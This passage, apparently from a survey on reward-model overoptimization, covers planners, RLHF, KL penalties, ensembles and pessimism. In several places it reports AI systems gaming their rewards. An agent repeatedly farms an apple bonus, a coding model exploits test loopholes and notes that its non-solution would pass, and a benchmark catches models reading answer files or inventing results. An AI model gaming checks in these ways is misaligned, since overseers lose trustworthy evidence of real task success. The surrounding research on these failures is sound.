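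In the arena with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true rewards, ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, including contractors' falls while they explored. In the arena with the blocks, only the ReQueST agent could do the task. The standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and collected almost no apples.

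The contractors also had to answer Talvitie's question. Apples appeared and disappeared in the imagined clips, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The contractors' written instructions were to draw 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow or an apple vanished, and to treat an apple that reappeared as a new one. These rules are reasonable, but nothing in the real arena determines them. The flicker still caused failures, because the predicted reward rose and fell with the apples.

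The safety result is weak evidence about strong search, because the planner was weak. It simulated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps in the world model, chose the one with the highest predicted return, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again. Every sequence was some number of turns in one direction followed by walking forward, so there were only about 200 different plans. Choosing the best of 128 is 7 bits of selection, compared with 13 bits in the earlier example of choosing one face out of 10,000.

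Even this planner exploited a flaw in its reward. The sketches gave high rewards for being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand next to one. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a programmed bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten an apple. Sometimes, though, the agent walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to collect the bonus, and then turned back to do it again. People wrote this faulty rule, so the error was not in a learned model. The bonus also means that the two apples don't cleanly measure what the human labels achieved.

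The reward model was hard to check in advance because its average error on held-out sketches was a poor guide to how well the agent did. Rahtz and colleagues ended up choosing the model's settings by running agents in the arena, which they note would not be possible in a real-world task. The method also assumes that people can recognize states that are unsafe or close to unsafe. That may be hard when a situation can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor.

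*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses less computation. A person drives a car inside the world model for a few minutes, mistakes included, then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice. If the reason is that the other clip was unsafe, the label is stronger, for example 1 instead of 0.75. In experiments with real users, these reasons could make the agent significantly safer, though it sometimes performed worse. But the method leaves out the step in which an optimizer looks for states that the reward model overrates, and the agent again plans by comparing random action sequences. The results therefore don't show that the reward model would hold up against a strong planner.

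### When people prefer the impossible plan

People who judge imagined behaviour can also reinforce the world model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes through a maze with the same start and goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. A person asked which route does the task better may choose the shorter one. The reward model then learns to score passing through walls highly, while the world model still predicts that it is possible.

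Talvitie's method would have the opposite effect because its labels come from the real outcome, whereas the person judges only the imagined one. In the real maze the agent would run into the wall, so the imagined state on the other side would get the reward for being stuck. Bhamidipaty and colleagues present the maze as an illustration and did not measure how often people choose the impossible route. Instructing contractors to reject impossible clips could also reduce the problem.

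The researchers propose asking people which clip looks more realistic and using the answers to train the world model. The score of a clip $\sigma$ is the log-probability that the world model gives to its transitions, and the chance that a person prefers clip $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ depends on the difference:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}},\qquad \ell(\sigma)=\sum_t \log \hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

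Training on the answers makes realistic transitions more probable under the world model. RENEW, a version of this method, focuses the questions on starting states where an ensemble of world models disagrees, because a planner is most likely to find exploitable errors there.

The test mazes ranged from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20 cells. With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of transitions that the world model predicted correctly from 84–88% to 94–97%. The same number of labels on randomly chosen starting states raised it to 90–93%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, labels on randomly chosen starting states made an already trained world model worse, while RENEW improved it.

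Comparisons contain much less information than recordings. The researchers needed about a million preference labels to learn a world model from scratch as well as they could from 1,000 recorded transitions. The approach therefore makes most sense for repairing a model when collecting new recordings would be dangerous or impossible. In these experiments, a program that knew the true outcome supplied the labels. The researchers measured prediction accuracy and model disagreement, but did not test whether a planner exploited the repaired model less.

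### Values that experience doesn't correct

Lin and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's value function, which supplies most of a plan's score, can greatly overestimate returns, and that more experience doesn't reliably correct this.

They traced the problem to a mismatch between the prior policy, whose return the value function learns to estimate, and the planner, which chooses the agent's actions. If the prior policy favours an action that the value function overrates, and the planner finds a better one, the agent never tries the overrated action. No bad result enters the data, so the value function keeps overrating it. The argument that experience corrects a planner's mistakes therefore applies only to mistakes that the agent acts on.

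Lin and colleagues compared the value function's estimates at the start of an episode with the average return of the prior policy over 100 episodes. The estimates exceeded the average return by 15% for a hopping robot with four action dimensions and by 231% for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, they exceeded it by 746% on one task and 2,159% on another.

They prove a bound on how far the planner's performance can exceed the prior policy's after each round of training. The bound adds up the world model's error, the planner's failure to find the best-scoring plan, and the previous round's performance gap and value error, each with a multiplier. Because one round's gap enters the next round's bound, errors can accumulate, but the bound is too loose to prove that they do. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of three steps, it would allow the gap alone to grow about 66-fold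 in a single round. They also show that if the two policies perform very differently, they must choose very different actions in some state.

The remedy is to add a term to the prior policy's training that pulls the policy towards actions the planner has taken. This change took fewer than ten lines of code and reduced the overestimate on all four tasks. It more than doubled the average return on a benchmark of humanoid locomotion tasks, but the improvement was slight on seven dog and humanoid tasks from another benchmark. A variant that only copied the planner's actions, without trying to maximize value, did almost as well on the two tasks where the researchers tried it, so staying close to familiar actions probably accounts for most of the gain.

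All these rewards came from the environment. Lin and colleagues leave reward-model error out of their proofs because they assume that developers usually know the reward function. That assumption fails when the reward comes from human judgements. A value function trained on scores from a reward model that learned from those judgements would also learn any errors in the scores, and keeping the two policies close would not remove them.

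### Harder search against human preferences

Bakshi and Bose varied the strength of search against reward models trained on human preferences, so their experiments are the most direct test of the alignment worry. Rahtz and colleagues used human labels but only a weak planner, and Talvitie's reward model was trained without human labels.

Their planner was MPPI with 256 action sequences of 20 steps. The sequences were noisy variations on the plan of a policy trained to copy recorded behaviour, so the search started from sensible actions. The researchers made the planner optimise more strongly by lowering MPPI's temperature, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring sequences. In the main experiments, the planner used the true simulator as its world model, so the learned reward was the only part of the score that could be wrong.

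The reward models for Half-cheetah and a one-legged hopping robot learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. Those for a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate learned from comparisons by a program that sometimes made mistakes and, in separate tests, from the researchers' own comparisons. The table gives the true return for gentle and hard search.

| Task | Source of the reward | Gentle search | Hard search |
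|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,000 human comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Half-cheetah | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopper | 2,000 human comparisons | 468 | 356 |
| Hopper | True reward | 575 | 396 |
| Drawer | 500 program comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer | 2,000 program comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Plate | 500 program comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Plate | 2,000 program comparisons | 977 | 319 |

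On Half-cheetah, the copied policy alone scored 412. Searching against the human-trained reward model raised the score to 480 when the search was gentle and lowered it to 262 when the search was hard. Harder search helped with the true reward, so the reward model caused the drop. The hopper result is less clear, because hard search lowered the return even with the true reward. The robot often fell over, and a 20-step plan is too short to show an upcoming fall.

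More labels made hard search safe on the drawer but not on the plate, where it did worse with 2,000 comparisons than with 500. Bakshi and Bose prove that, for simple linear reward models, more labels are needed the more the planner's proposals vary relative to the labelled examples. Extra labels on the same kind of examples may therefore leave the plans the planner tends to choose as poorly covered as before.

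The most striking failure came on the drawer task with human labels. One researcher compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which had the higher true return, and 97.6% of the judgements were correct, excluding "can't tell" answers. With the gentlest search, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below it never did. The copied policy had opened it in all ten runs without any search. A set of 500 labels from both researchers did no better. This is only one task, and on the plate task the planner exploited the reward model trained on human labels less than the one trained on the program's labels.

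The copied policy may protect the robot less over a whole episode than at a single step. Nearly all its proposals are sensible, and selecting one plan out of 256 amounts to only 8 bits. But the planner makes a new selection at each of the 150 steps in an episode, which could add up to as much as 1,200 bits.

Accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 75% and 97% even when hard search cut the true return by up to 76%, so it did not reveal the damage. Much weaker selection could also hurt results. When a reward model trained on 500 program comparisons picked the best of the sampled actions, the results were worse than taking a single noisy action once there were 16 to choose from.

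Bakshi and Bose report that the effect persists when a learned world model replaces the simulator, and when the reward model scores images. The detailed numbers above come from the true simulator, so they measure how much damage a learned reward can do on its own, but not whether errors in a world model would add to that damage or partly hide it. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. ReQueST's high-reward trajectories serve the same purpose, but the user sees them before the agent carries them out.

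## Whether fine-tuning a language model is different

PlaNet's search starts from random joint movements. A language model has already learned to continue human-written text, so even before any reward training, most of what it produces resembles something a person might write. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's comparisons of answers, train a reward model on them and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Training also penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point. Some alignment researchers expect this kind of optimization to exploit a reward model's errors much less than a planner does.

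### The price of leaving the prior

Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model, the prior policy, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score. Fine-tuning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of moving one nat from the prior. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact solution:

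$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The reward changes the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores. If scores never differ by more than 10 and $\beta=1$, that factor is at most about 22,000. An answer that is a trillion times less likely than a sensible one under the prior would still be at least 45 million times less likely after fine-tuning, however wrong its score is.

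Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used an optimizer to search for the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a reward model called Starling 7B would score highest. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, while ordinary answers from the chat model Llama 2 averaged 0.33. A search with no prior would choose that sequence once it found it. But Llama 2 gave the sequence a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. At $\beta=0.1$, its higher score would multiply its odds by about 190 million, far too little to offset such a low probability. $\beta$ would have to fall below about 0.0014 before the sequence could compete with ordinary answers.

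The protection covers only answers that the prior finds unlikely. A flattering or needlessly long answer is quite likely under the prior, so the penalty does little to prevent it if the reward model overrates flattery or length. The length of the answer matters too, because the divergence adds up over tokens, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t}))\big].$$

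Here $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer. Small selections added up in the same way over the 150 steps of Bakshi and Bose's robot episodes.

### Planners and language models on one scale

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the prior and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves from the prior, rank all possible answers by score and let $u$ be an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from the prior is

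$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ the formula gives 1.8 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, though many researchers had used it as if it were exact. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-$n$ can never move it more than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when the $n$ samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with long texts.

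We can measure the cross-entropy planner on the same scale if we simplify it. Suppose each round keeps exactly the best-scoring tenth of the current distribution, and the next round samples only from that tenth. (One such round is a quantilizer, a design discussed under limits on search.) Each round makes the surviving plans ten times as likely, which adds $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats. After 30 rounds, the number Tian and colleagues used, the planner has moved about 69 nats from its starting distribution.

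| Method | Selection | Nats from the starting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | 1 of 16 | 1.8 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 1 of 256 | 4.5 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 1 of 60,000 | 10 |
| TD-MPC2's planner, idealized | best eighth, 6 rounds | 12.5 |
| PlaNet's planner, idealized | best tenth, 10 rounds | 23 |
| Tian and colleagues' planner, idealized | best tenth, 30 rounds | 69 |

The last three rows are only illustrations, because a real planner refits bell curves to the elites and samples from those curves, not just from the elites. The refitted curves can end up even further from the starting ones. If a plan contains 50 numbers, and the search leaves each curve a tenth as wide as at the start and shifted by one starting standard deviation, the divergence is about 115 nats.

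The large numbers come from repetition. A planner with 30 rounds of 300 candidates looks at 9,000 plans, and picking the best of 9,000 independent plans would give a divergence of only about 8 nats. The planner gets further because every round samples near the previous round's winners. Reinforcement learning on a language model also works this way, since each update starts from the policy that the last update produced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while for best-of-$n$ it is only about $\log n$. Fine-tuning therefore has no built-in limit of a few nats, and any limit has to come from the penalty or from stopping early.

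The same KL divergence can also have different effects in different settings. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same change in reward, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a tiny change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal. Much of PlaNet's divergence comes from turning random twitching into purposeful movement, which a language model doesn't need to do. So a divergence of 69 nats from random noise isn't necessarily more dangerous than 10 nats from human text. But the planner's prior rules out very little, since sensible and absurd plans are about equally unlikely under random noise.

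### MuZero's search also has a prior

MuZero's tree search starts from a learned policy and favours the moves that this policy finds likely. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that this resembles the penalized objective for language models. The proportions in which the search visits the available actions approximate the distribution $\mathbf{y}$ that maximizes

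$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\mathbf{y}),\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A|+N},$$

where $q(a)$ is the value that the search has estimated for action $a$, $N$ is the number of simulations, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $c$ is a constant. With 18 actions and $c=1$, the weight $\lambda_N$ is 0.104 after 50 simulations and 0.035 after 800. More search therefore weakens the hold of the prior.

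The divergence in this objective is the reverse of the usual one for language models. It mainly penalises a policy for giving very low probability to actions that are likely under the prior, and barely penalises it for favouring an action that is unlikely under the prior. For best-of-16, the bound is 1.8 nats in the usual direction and 12.2 nats in the reverse direction, according to a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

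MuZero's solution is also different. It is $\lambda_N\pi_0(a)/(\alpha-q(a))$, with $\alpha$ chosen so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the prior gives one action 99.9% and another 0.1%, and the search values them at 0.4 and 0.9. At 50 simulations, the language-model formula would give the unlikely action 11% of the probability and MuZero's would give it 79%, so MuZero's penalty offers little protection if the 0.9 is a mistake.

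Another safeguard is that the search must try an action before it can overrate it. In this example, if the search counts an untried action's value as zero, it first tries an action with a prior of 0.1% after about 160,000 simulations. Grill and colleagues treat this delay as a weakness, because the search can also miss good actions. They replaced the visit counts with the exact solution and sampled from it during the search, which improved play greatly at five simulations per move and slightly at 50.

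Both systems trade reward against distance from a prior, but their priors have different sources. MuZero's prior keeps learning from its own searches, so it can drift towards moves that the value network overrates. In RLHF, the prior is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the reward training, so an overrated answer never becomes more likely under it. Dreamer 4 trains inside a learned world model, but it is closer to RLHF in this respect because its prior is a frozen policy that copied human players. A system's protection against overrated actions depends on where its prior came from and how strongly the penalty keeps the system close to it, and either kind of system can have a good prior or a bad one.

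### Language models that exploit reward models

Gao and colleagues carried out the classic test of whether the penalty is enough. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against the small reward models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

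$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a'-b'\log d),$$

where the constants depend on the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$ and so tolerated more optimization.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the small reward model's score at any given distance from the prior, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits how far the model moves without steering it away from the reward model's flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that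 train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable agent automatically finds more flaws, though they compared only two sizes. They calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh labels $k$ times along the way would add $b'd\log k$ to the final gold score. This supports the argument that new labels correct a planner's mistakes, but each further retraining adds less.

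More labels at the start also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, so any divergence beyond about 9 nats adds risk without raising the ceiling. With the same $p$, the bound would justify a planner's 69 nats only with around $5\times10^{31}$ comparisons. The simplified model assumes that a label on one response provides no information about other responses, so real reward models can do better than these figures.

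In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of people, Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true reward that best-of-$n$ could reach. This reward grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as they had predicted. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly.

A penalty on divergence from the prior can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high predicted reward at almost zero divergence, with no improvement in true quality. Suppose the chance that one of the prior's answers scores above $x$ is $1/x^3$. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising the frequency of such answers to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average score but only 0.013 nats of divergence. If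 the scores had a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require at least 1.1 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the errors have thin tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and found that the scores were mostly close to normally distributed. The sequence their optimizer found is also evidence against heavy tails, because a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have diverged from Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

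Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, show that fine-tuning can lead a language model to answers that fool a reward model. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. The training started from an ordinary chat model and succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the highly rated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

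Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning supports the view that the two kinds of search differ, since fine-tuning found few of the flaws that a directed search found easily. In a test with a gold reward model, they trained a language model on the target's score alone for three times as many steps as gave the best results, well past the point where training began to do harm. About 8% of its answers to new prompts counted as successful attacks, or 1% under a stricter definition, while the model trained to look for flaws succeeded on all of the prompts. They then added about 1,000 of the answers that fooled the reward model to its training data, labelled as the worse choice. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and fine-tuning could run three times as long before the language model began to exploit the reward model.

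### How far current training moves a model

The phrase "small updates" fits the RLHF of the early 2020s better than the training of recent reasoning models. In much of their training, a program sets the reward by checking, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Many developers do this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains why program-checked rewards changed the role of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the language model among the kinds of answers on which a learned reward model is reliable, but a checkable answer needs no reward model.

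Papers now differ in how they use the penalty. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trains a medical reasoning model, sets the penalty's weight to zero, partly because the policy moved far from its starting point with or without it. The training recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the frozen copy with a more recent version of the model. The prior is therefore updated during training, much as MuZero's prior is updated toward the results of its search. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) still describes the penalty as key to preventing excessive drift.

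The measured distance depends heavily on what researchers count. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with 4 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on competition maths. Training raised its success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%, yet the two versions preferred different next tokens at only about 4% of positions. When the original version used the trained version's choices at only those positions, it recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

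The answers were about 6,200 tokens long, so 4% is roughly 250 changed choices in each. Suppose training raised the probability of the preferred token at each of these positions from 40% to 80%. Each change would then contribute about 0.33 nats of KL, and the whole answer about 84 nats, more than the idealized planner's 69. These probabilities are made up for illustration, but they show that an update can have a large KL even if it changes only a small fraction of tokens.

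Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that reinforcement learning changed the models' output mostly at the very start of the answer. It raised the probability of opening with a paragraph break and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and of opening with "Alright" and a comma from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. These changes alone amount to a divergence of at least 0.7 nats for Olmo-3-7B and 1.2 nats for Qwen3-14B, about the same as best-of-4 and best-of-8. The divergence after the first two tokens was small, but it could still add up over thousands of tokens.

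These few nats had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues forced the untrained Olmo model to begin with its cue, its accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues recovered only 35% of the improvement by forcing an opening, on harder problems with a smaller model. Both results fit Gao and colleagues' warning that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. Here the change brought out a skill, but a similarly small change from the prior could bring out something harmful if the prior contained it.

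The experiments also suggest that the prior does not simply imitate people. In the data for the last stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (machine-generated worked solutions) began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the last stage of training. The new model reached 37% accuracy when forced to begin with "Chicken", compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited data. The prior therefore depends on what developers put into the training data, including text written by other AI systems.

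Fine-tuning can make unlikely behaviour likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) follows a small language model trained on chess. In one position, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. Over 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move became the model's first choice, though a different wrong move also kept substantial probability.

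Even without a KL penalty, the prior has some influence, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model tries. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses an idealized version of training and concludes that, without the penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. This suggests that if the reward accepts a shortcut as valid, and the shortcut is more likely under the prior than a genuine solution, training will settle on the shortcut.

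All of these measurements come from small, openly available models, and the largest update at a leading company could be quite different. Training logs can also mislead when it is unclear whether the divergence is per token or for the whole answer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that the divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run on school maths. If that is an average per token, the total divergence for a 300-token answer is about 25 nats, but if it covers the whole answer, the divergence is smaller than best-of-2 would produce.

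### Exploiting the test

Many recent cases of language models cheating involve no learned reward model. A test or a grading program awards the points directly, so the reward contains no prediction error, and the fault lies in what the developers chose to measure. Byrnes's robot with the heroin drips was the same kind of failure. These cases show that reinforcement learning can lead a model that started out imitating text to cheat, but not that a language model seeks out errors in a learned reward model.

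Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, using tests with three known loopholes. One loophole lets a program return an object that is treated as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeds. The share of these tests that the model passed rose to 86%. On a complete set of tests without the loopholes, its pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. By step 140, the model had written in one explanation that its solution didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

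The prior gave little protection against this. An object that equals everything is a known programming trick, so a model trained on code presumably assigns it a far higher probability than the token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found. Imitating people rules out gibberish, but it can also teach a model how to cheat, because people write about cheating. When Beigi and colleagues closed some of the loopholes, the model switched to the remaining ones.

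*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether finished models cheat on tasks that offer shortcuts, such as reading a file of answers left in the workspace or inventing results that the checking program doesn't verify. Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but cheated in 0.6% of cases. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

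The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, but it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training differed in other ways too. Besides heavy reinforcement learning, task difficulty also affected the rate among the 13 models. Harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, raised the rate for every model, including to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5, since a shortcut becomes relatively more attractive when honest work takes longer.

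Better test design removed most of the problem. Thaman restricted access to files, checked each step and protected the grading code, and the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in how many tasks the models completed. Developers can read a grading program and close its gaps one by one, but they can't read a learned reward model the same way, so they have to search for its flaws, as Bukharin and colleagues did.

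## Whether pessimism and uncertainty estimates are enough

Developers can also look for flaws by training several networks for the same task and checking where their predictions differ. Networks trained on the same data from different random weights usually give similar answers on familiar inputs, but may give quite different ones elsewhere. A planner can treat this disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and lower a plan's score accordingly. Researchers call this pessimism because the planner uses a low estimate of a plan's return wherever the models are uncertain.

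### How the remedies work

The mildest remedy is to average over several world models, as in PETS, a planner that Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in 2018. PETS simulates each plan in several models separately and averages the predicted returns. If one of five models overrates a plan by 10, the average rises by only 2. But PETS still ranks plans by their average return, regardless of how much the models disagree.

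Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, added a penalty. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out, so experience never corrects its mistakes. Their agent trains a policy on short imagined rollouts with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the world model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the price of uncertainty.

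If $u$ is never smaller than the world model's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalized return is a lower bound on the real return of every policy. This holds because each step in the world model adds an error to the predicted return equal to the difference in value between the predicted next state and the real one, and the penalty is at least as large as that difference.

The guarantee requires a very large penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a state's value can be as high as 100. A world model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state can therefore misjudge the return by 0.99, so the penalty has to be about that large, nearly the maximum reward for a step. The proof also assumes that the estimate $u$ never understates the world model's error. Yu and colleagues used a heuristic for $u$, the variance that the learned model itself predicts,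 so the guarantee doesn't cover the agent they tested. It doesn't cover a learned reward either, because the proof assumes that the reward function is known. Extending it to a human-trained reward model would require subtracting a further term at least as large as that model's error, and it is hard to see how to bound that error reliably.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, ends an imagined rollout in a bad state when the world models disagree by more than a set amount. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which a hard threshold forbids.

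Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, dropped the uncertainty estimate and trained the world model as the policy's opponent. The policy learns to raise its predicted value $V$, and the world model $\hat T$ alternately learns to minimize

$$\lambda V - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log \hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $D$ is the recorded data. The second term keeps the model accurate on the recordings. Elsewhere, nothing restrains the first term, and the model drifts towards predicting bad outcomes. This opponent can lower rewards as well as change states, because $\hat T$ predicts both. The theory behind the method says that the true environment is, with high probability, among the models that fit the recordings, so the worst of those models gives a lower bound on the real value.

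Developers can also train several reward models on people's judgements and score each plan by the models' average score, by that average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, or by the lowest score any of them gives.

### Three plans and five models

Suppose a planner has five models and subtracts one standard deviation of their scores from the average.

| Plan | Scores from the five models | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest score |
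|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 14, 6, 15, 5, 15 | 11 | 6.5 | 5 |
| C | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If only A and B are available, a planner that uses the average chooses B, and so does a planner that has only the first, third or fifth model. Penalizing disagreement makes the planner choose A. If plan C, whose true value is 2, is also available, the planner chooses it under every rule in the table, because all five models make the same mistake about it and there is no disagreement to penalize.

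The same weakness appears when the errors are only partly shared. Suppose each model's error about a plan has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $m$ models has a typical error of about $\sigma\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/m}$, while the spread among the models is about $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With five models and a correlation of 0.9, the average is typically off by $0.96\sigma$ and the models differ by $0.32\sigma$, so the planner would subtract about a third of what it should. Adding models wouldn't help much, because the average's typical error can't fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$.

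Models of the same kind that learn from the same recordings or the same people's labels are likely to share errors. Any model trained on the mislabelled Wall data would learn the same mistake, and penalizing disagreement between models on that data helped much less than correcting the labels.

An adversarial world model like RAMBO's has an advantage here in principle, because it is trained to find bad outcomes that the recordings don't rule out, instead of relying on models to disagree by chance. If plan C goes beyond the recordings, the adversarial model could learn to predict that the plan fails. If the recordings themselves are wrong, as on Wall, it has no advantage over the other methods.

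### Gains on recorded data

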